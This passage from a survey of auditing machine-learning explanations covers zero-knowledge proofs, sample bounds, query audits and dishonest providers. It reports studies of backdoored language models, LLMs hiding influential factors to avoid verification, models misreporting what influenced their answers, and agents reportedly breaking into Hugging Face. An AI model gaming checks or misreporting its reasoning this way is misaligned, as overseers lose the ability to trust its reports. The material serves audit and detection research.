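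*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) uses commitments and zero-knowledge proofs to show that a provider ran a version of LIME correctly, on the same model that made the decision. The provider and the customer each contribute a random number to the sampling, so the provider can't try different seeds until it likes the result. For neural networks and standard LIME, producing a proof took at most 1.5 minutes and checking it took 0.12 seconds.

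A proof that the provider computed an explanation correctly removes several of the provider's choices, provided that someone else sets the method and settings. But the negative results already assume correct computation, so the proof doesn't make explanations informative about a complicated model. One version of the system comes closer to supplying the missing limit by using a stability radius, a distance from any typical case within which the decision never changes. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the provider could prove this radius once for the whole model. They leave open how to choose it, and a single unstable case could make it very small.

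### Ruling out models and changing beliefs

The framework counts only what a recipient can rule out with certainty, but someone with probabilistic beliefs can also learn from an explanation that rules nothing out. The wiggly credit score is possible, but ordinary training is unlikely to produce a wiggle that happens to reverse the slope at one applicant's income. So an engineer who trained the model in the usual way can treat the gradient as evidence, though not as proof. Günther and colleagues leave a probabilistic version of their framework to future work.

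How much the worst case matters depends on who chose the model. Misleading models may be rare if nobody chose the model with the explanation in mind, but a provider that wants a clean explanation may search for them, as in the earlier experiments with Rashomon sets. In the example where a method gives a clean result for 90% of acceptable models and 20% of unacceptable ones, the evidential weight is 4.5. The weight falls to $0.90 / 0.28 \approx 3.2$ if providers designed a tenth of the unacceptable models to pass, and to 0.9 if they designed all of them to pass.

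Attributions can also fail outside the worst case, on networks that nobody designed to mislead. Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions revealed the effect of changing a feature. SHAP and integrated gradients, which are both complete and linear, were close to random guessing in almost every test. Simpler methods such as LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

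A method can also be right fairly often and still provide almost no evidence. Consider models of the form $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ comes from a standard normal distribution. In the reference data, $x$ averages 0 and $x^2$ averages 0.6. At $x = 1$, the output rises with $x$ if $a$ is above 0.5, but the attribution is $0.4a - 1$, which is positive only if $a$ is above 2.5. The attribution therefore has the wrong sign when $a$ is between 0.5 and 2.5, which is true of about 30% of models. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate an error rate between 25% and 50% for a family of models like this.

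The output falls with $x$ in 69% of these models, so an attribution whose sign is right 70% of the time adds little information. A negative attribution reduces the probability that the output rises only from 30.9% to 30.4%. A positive attribution would prove that the output rises, but fewer than one model in 100 produces one.

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) measure an explanation's value by how much it improves the decisions of someone who reasons by Bayes' rule. They prove that an ideal doctor who already has a patient's data and the model's prediction gains nothing from an explanation computed from these, although it may help a real doctor who has missed something in the data. Unlike the doctor, who is uncertain about the patient's disease, an examiner is uncertain about the model. The applicant's data and one prediction don't reveal the model, so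 an explanation can help even an examiner who reasons perfectly.

The same measure applies to the examiner who is 70% confident that a model is acceptable and approves any model more likely than not to be. Without an explanation, this examiner approves every model and is right 70% of the time. With a preset method that gives clean results for 90% of acceptable models and 30% of unacceptable ones, the examiner approves only models with clean results and is right $0.7 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 84\%$ of the time. If the bank can produce a clean explanation for 95% of models of either kind, the explanation doesn't change the examiner's confidence, so the examiner still approves every model and is right 70% of the time.

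## Checking explanations and using them in an audit

A preset method raises the examiner's accuracy from 70% to 84% only if the bank actually runs it. A dishonest bank could send each applicant a plausible explanation unrelated to its model. Applicants who suspect this could pool their letters and look for explanations that don't fit the decisions.

### How many letters applicants would need

*Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) calculates how many letters this would take. In its framework, an explanation of the decision about case $x$ consists of a region $R_x$ around the case and a simple rule $g_x$ that should reproduce the model's decisions there. For example, a bank might tell an applicant that it refuses everyone who earns less than £25,000 and owes more than £10,000. This explanation is an anchor, so its rule gives the same decision throughout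 the region. Gradients and LIME fit the framework as linear rules that hold close to the case. SHAP doesn't fit, because its attributions don't specify a region or predict anyone else's decision.

The applicants have a random sample of $n$ cases, with the decision and the explanation for each, but they can't put further questions to the model. They want to know how often a rule is wrong within its own region, which is its local loss:

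$$L(x) = \Pr_{x'}\bigl[g_x(x') \neq f(x') \mid x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x'$ is a random person. The explainability loss is the share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least $\gamma$, a threshold that the applicants choose:

$$L_\gamma = \Pr_x\bigl[L(x) \ge \gamma\bigr]$$

The threshold distinguishes situations that have the same average local loss. If 10% of explanations are wrong half of the time and the rest are perfect, the average local loss is 5%, the same as if every explanation were wrong 5% of the time. With $\gamma = 0.1$, the explainability loss is 10% in the first situation and zero in the second.

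The last quantity is locality, the share of the population that falls in the smallest region:

$$\lambda = \inf_x \Pr_{x'}\bigl[x' \in R_x\bigr]$$

The bank can more easily give an accurate rule if the rule covers a small region. If the region contains only the applicant, the rule can't be wrong about anyone else, but nobody can check it.

Let $\varepsilon_1$ be the error that the applicants will tolerate in the threshold, $\varepsilon_2$ the error they will tolerate in the estimated share, and $\varepsilon$ the larger of the two. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, for any way of checking, there are a model and a set of anchors for which the applicants have at least a one in three chance of a wrong estimate if

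$$n \le \frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. They also describe a method that splits the letters into two halves and tests the rules from the first half on the people in the second. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it needs at most

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon_2^2} + \frac{1}{\lambda\,\gamma^2\,\varepsilon_1^2}$$

letters. For small tolerances, both bounds grow roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$, so halving the size of the regions about doubles the number of letters.

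An explanation's region shrinks very quickly as its rule restricts more features. Suppose a model uses 20 independent features, each spread evenly over its range, and the region covers a tenth of every range. The region then holds $0.1^{20} = 10^{-20}$ of the population. If all 8 billion people on Earth applied, the chance that any of them fell into a particular applicant's region would be about 1 in 12 billion, so in practice no second case will fall in it. To hold even 1% of the population, the region would have to cover 79% of every feature's range, and the explanation would hardly be local.

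| Features the rule restricts to a tenth of their range | Share of the population in the region | Other people expected in the region among 10,000 letters |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 1 in $10^{20}$ | $10^{-16}$ |

Real features are often correlated, so a region usually contains more people than this. Short rules are also much easier to check than long ones, whatever the total number of features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that people can audit anchors for simple tabular data. Defendants in the COMPAS study could compare their justifications because each one mentioned at most three features.

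A provider can't always use larger regions and keep its explanations accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which all the data lie on three concentric spheres in $d$ dimensions, and the model makes one decision on the middle sphere and the opposite decision on the other two. For a case on the outer sphere, any explanation that uses a linear rule inside a ball either is wrong about at least a sixth of the people in its region or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population. With 20 features, that is about one person in 1.2 billion.

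Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues (2026) reach a related result for anchors in *Learning Conditional Averages*. A finite sample of decisions is enough to estimate the share of approvals in each person's region, for every possible population, if and only if two numbers are finite. One is the size of the largest group of people, none of them in another's region, to whom the possible models could give any combination of decisions. The other is the size of the largest such group in which each person's region also contains someone with the opposite decision. Many small, separate regions make these numbers large, which supports the earlier negative result. Even applicants who knew the model exactly could fail to estimate the share of approvals in a region, because it also depends on which people are in it.

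Applicants could still catch some false explanations by luck. If a rule allows no exceptions, one person in its region who got the opposite decision refutes it. But a pool of letters without contradictions is weak evidence that the explanations are accurate if hardly anyone falls in anyone else's region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that groups of users with only decisions and explanations can't audit the explanations of complex models with many features, and that someone with more access has to do it. They also stress that passing the check is necessary but not sufficient for trust, since an accurate explanation can mislead in other ways.

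### Whether correct explanations save an examiner work

An examiner who can query the model doesn't have to wait for a second applicant to fall into a region, because they can make up cases inside it. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) shows that if the examiner tests $n$ realistic cases from the region, the measured share of exceptions is off by $\Delta$ or more with probability at most $2e^{-2\Delta^2 n}$. Getting within five percentage points with 95% certainty therefore takes at most 738 queries, whether the model has two features or 20. The examiner does need to know what realistic applicants in that region look like.

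The main question in *XAudit* is how much effort explanations can save if they are correct. The examiner wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature such as postcode, meaning that some pair of applicants who differ only in postcode get different decisions. Without explanations, they can test random pairs. If a share $\varepsilon$ of all pairs would reveal the sensitivity, and the examiner accepts a probability $\delta$ of missing it, they need about

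$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{1}{\delta}$$

pairs. If postcode changes the decision for one pair in 1,000, this comes to about 3,000 pairs for 95% certainty.

For a linear model, the nearest counterfactual alone can replace all of this. The shortest route to the cut-off is at right angles to it, so the changes from the applicant to the nearest counterfactual are proportional to the model's weights. The bank scores applicants at $0.5 \times \text{income} - 10 \times \text{flag}$, with a cut-off of 20. For the applicant with an income of 30 and a flag of 1, the nearest counterfactual has an income of about 30.075 and a flag of about −0.50. No real applicant could have that flag, but the changes of 0.075 and −1.50 are in the same ratio as the weights of 0.5 and −10, so the examiner learns from one query that the model uses postcode. If the bank instead sent the true statement that an income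 of 60 would have been enough, the examiner would learn nothing about postcode.

Anchors are less reliable. In the worst case they add no information beyond the decision, because the region may extend only in directions that don't help to locate the cut-off. The examiner then needs more queries as the number of features grows, as they would without explanations. Typical anchors did much better in experiments. Yadav and colleagues took up to 30 extra cases from each region and treated the decisions on those cases as known. On US census data, this gave a more accurate estimate of a linear model's weights with less than half as many queries.

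For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of conditions that led to the decision. The examiner checks whether the path contains the suspect feature and, if not, changes another feature to reach a different branch. In the worst case, the number of queries grows with the number of nodes in the tree, but the averages over 1,000 runs were far lower:

| Dataset | Levels in the tree | Nodes | Average queries with paths | Average queries with random tests |
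|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 9 | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Income | 15 | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover | 15 | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 9 | 234 | 17 | 176 |
| Credit default | 15 | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All of these trees used the suspect feature, so the table shows how quickly an examiner finds a sensitivity when there is one. Confirming that a tree doesn't use the feature takes much longer, because the examiner has to follow every path.

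These results partly counter the claim by Bordt and colleagues that an examiner who can query the model doesn't need the bank's explanations. Explanations can make a search much faster, but *XAudit* assumes that the bank explains truthfully by an agreed method and that the examiner knows the type of model. If an explanation points to postcode, the examiner can confirm it with a few queries. If it doesn't, the examiner has to trust or check it, and checking can take more queries than a direct test. Verifying one anchor to within five points takes 738 queries, while 59 random pairs are enough to find a sensitivity that affects 5% of pairs. Checking that a counterfactual is the nearest one can be computationally hard for some types of model.

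Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the provider is likely to lie, so Bordt and colleagues' advice still holds in an adversarial setting. But an internal auditor who trusts the development team could save a lot of time by asking for decision paths.

Other information from the model can also reduce the number of queries an audit needs. *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026) describes audits of the difference in approval rates between groups. For one model, the audit needed an average of 2,349 cases when the auditor saw only decisions, and 708 when the auditor saw the raw output that the model converts into a probability. When the bank hands over raw outputs, it has no explanation method to choose, but a gap in outputs is only an approximate guide to a gap in decisions.

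Explanations sometimes contain information that decisions lack. *When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) examines language models that classify a text and give a written reason. Someone may have tampered with the training data so that a hidden trigger changes the label. When the trigger changed the label, the written reason often no longer matched the text, and an auditor could spot the mismatch from a single query without knowing the trigger. The method has trouble with attacks that also disguise the explanation. The paper calls explanations "useful traces, not certificates" and recommends using them to decide which cases to examine more closely.

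### Answers prepared for the audit

Direct tests can also fail, because the provider supplies the answers. *XAudit* acknowledges that if a bank answers every query with a different model from the one it uses for customers, no set of queries will reveal it.

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much other kinds of access help. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how many queries each could make, how large it was and how much of the audited model it could see. The first task was to estimate the gap between the model's average predictions for two groups. With a reasonably large auditor network, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while access to the model's internal layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This supports measuring fairness directly from queries, as long as the answers are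 honest.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's response to a different case, chosen so that the decision changed but still looked plausible. Auditors who saw only decisions scored about 0.50 at telling these responses from honest ones, however many queries they made. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Seeing the raw output added 0.08 on average, the layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input another 0.05. Goyal and colleagues used small classifiers with five input features, so the exact figures may not hold for a bank's model.

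Auditors sometimes can't even query the model. Goyal and colleagues report that after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working for six days on seven agreed questions. They could not query the main model involved.

An auditor can also detect altered answers by using information that the provider doesn't have. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) proposes that auditors collect cases whose right answers they already know. A provider that changes its answers to look fair will usually get more of these cases wrong. But if it knows which cases the auditor holds, it can choose answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass, so the auditor has to keep the cases private and can't use a public benchmark.

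The bank with a 20-point gap in approval rates shows how visible the change might be. To hide the gap, the bank tells the auditor that it approved 20 more of its 100 minority applicants. Suppose its real decisions are wrong for 10% of people and it picks the 20 without regard to who will repay. The error rate for the minority group then rises to

$$0.8 \times 10\% + 0.2 \times 90\% = 26\%$$

The error rate for all applicants rises only from 10% to 11.6%, because the minority is a tenth of the total. An auditor who looked only at overall accuracy could easily miss this. The bank could also hide more by changing the decisions it was least sure about.

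Garcia Bourrée and colleagues point to discrepancies in data that Meta provided to researchers, and to criticism that Facebook's recommendation algorithm behaved differently before and during a study. An auditor needs to be able to find such discrepancies, whether or not they are accidental.

### What a cryptographic proof can guarantee

ExpProof, the 2025 system that proves a provider ran LIME correctly, also prevents the bank from using one model for the audit and another for customers. It does this by having everyone check their proof against the same published commitment to the model's weights.

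The system also shows that verifying an explanation can take less computation than finding it. LIME has to find the linear surrogate with the lowest loss, and a proof that repeated this search would be slow. Yadav and colleagues instead have the provider supply a number that is provably no higher than the lowest possible loss. If the surrogate has a loss of 0.212 and this number is 0.211, its loss is at most 0.001 above the lowest possible, however the provider found the surrogate.

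The experiments used very small models and datasets with 14 to 23 features. The neural networks had two layers of 16 units, and the random forests had five or six trees. A version of LIME that first searches for the nearest opposite decision took almost five minutes per proof, while ordinary LIME took just over one minute.

Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that ExpProof can't stop a provider from training the model itself to produce innocent-looking explanations for biased decisions. This is a serious gap because, if providers designed every unacceptable model to pass, an examiner would learn almost nothing from a clean explanation, even one that ExpProof had correctly certified.

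Closing the gap requires a proof about training. *ZKBoost* (2026) provides one for XGBoost, a widely used program for training boosted trees. The proof shows that the provider has a dataset from which the stated training procedure produces the committed model, without revealing the data or the model. This prevents the provider from secretly adding a reward for clean explanations to the procedure. But the provider could still train 100 models by the stated procedure and prove the training of the one with the most convenient explanations, so the examiner still needs a plan registered in advance. The proof also doesn't show that the data are accurate or complete.

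*zkLLMPoT* (2026) extends proofs of training to large language models. Proving time is still a major obstacle for these models, even when the provider only has to prove how it computed an answer. According to *zkComposer* (2026), an existing system took 147.7 seconds to prove 64 tokens (words or parts of words) of a language model's output, about 1,560 times as long as generating the response took on the same machine. A lender that makes one decision per applicant could accept such a delay more easily than a company that answers millions of questions a day.

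### Audit rules that reward silence

Cryptography can force a provider to run a particular method, but many reports are just statements about what mattered in a decision. An examiner who can check only some of these reports has to choose which ones. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that an obvious way of choosing makes reports less honest.

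In the experiment, a language model answers a question and then rates how much each part of the input influenced its answer, from 0 to 1. Let $p_j$ be the rating for factor $j$, and let $\Delta_j$ be the probability that replacing the factor changes the answer. The verifier replaces the factor $n$ times and records how often the answer changes. The penalty is the squared difference between this measured share and the rating. On average it equals

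$$(p_j - \Delta_j)^2 + \frac{\Delta_j(1-\Delta_j)}{n}$$

An honest rating makes the first term zero. The second term comes from random measurement error, which the model can avoid only by skipping the check.

If the verifier chooses which factors to check without looking at the ratings, the model does best by rating them honestly. If the verifier instead checks the factors rated as important more often, the model does best by rating everything at zero, which avoids all checks and penalties. Rewarding the model for each factor it reports doesn't solve this, because it then gains by exaggerating factors that had no influence.

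Zhang and colleagues propose reserving a share of the checks for factors chosen regardless of the ratings, without increasing the total number. They prove that honest ratings beat complete silence if this share is above a threshold. When all factors have the same influence $\Delta$, the threshold simplifies to

$$\alpha^* = \frac{1-\Delta}{1-\Delta+n\Delta}$$

| How often replacing a factor changes the answer | Replacements per check | Share of checks to reserve |
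|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 50% | 3 | 25% |
| 50% | 10 | 9% |
| 10% | 3 | 75% |

Using data from 4,000 answers, Zhang and colleagues first tested the rules on a simulated agent that always chose the most profitable ratings. When checks followed the ratings, the agent rated 63.1% of factors correctly and suppressed the other 36.9%. When a bonus was available, it exaggerated 63.1% of factors. Because the two figures match, the 63.1% were probably the factors with no influence, which would mean that the agent suppressed essentially every influential factor under the first rule. Reserving 10% of the checks raised correct ratings to about 98%.

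That 10% reserve may not be enough elsewhere. It probably worked because most factors in the test questions either always changed the answer or never did. A bank's use of ethnicity might change only a few decisions, and the table suggests that weak influences need a much larger reserve. An examiner could instead always test ethnicity, whatever the bank reports. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by letting the verifier give more of the reserved checks to factors it considers especially important.

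Five commercial language models followed the same incentives when they could see the expected reward for each report. They overwhelmingly chose silence under the first rule and honesty when the checks did not depend on the report. They adapted much less when they saw only a description of the rule and had to work out the best report themselves. A bank's lawyers would probably work it out sooner than the models did.

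Models can also give false reports when they have no incentive to. In one example, a model was given an account of an interview in which Helen did badly on mathematics questions and John did well, and it answered that John was good at mathematics. In tests, changing the candidates' gender or qualifications changed the answer, but the model had rated the influence of both at zero. A verifier who checked only the factors the model rated highly would have missed this.

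Access to a language model's internals may help expose false statements, but so far it works mainly for the kinds of lie a detector was trained on. Goyal and colleagues trained detectors on replies from models instructed to deceive. With access to one internal layer and 100 examples, the detectors scored 0.92 on average, slightly better than the 0.90 they reached with 3,000 examples and no internal access. With full access and all the data, they scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on but only 0.67 on other kinds.

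A penalty can also distort explanations that the bank computes honestly. If the bank faced a fine for any attribution to postcode, it could switch from the postcode model to the branch model and keep refusing mostly the same people. Switching would not help it avoid a fine based on the difference in approval rates between postcodes.
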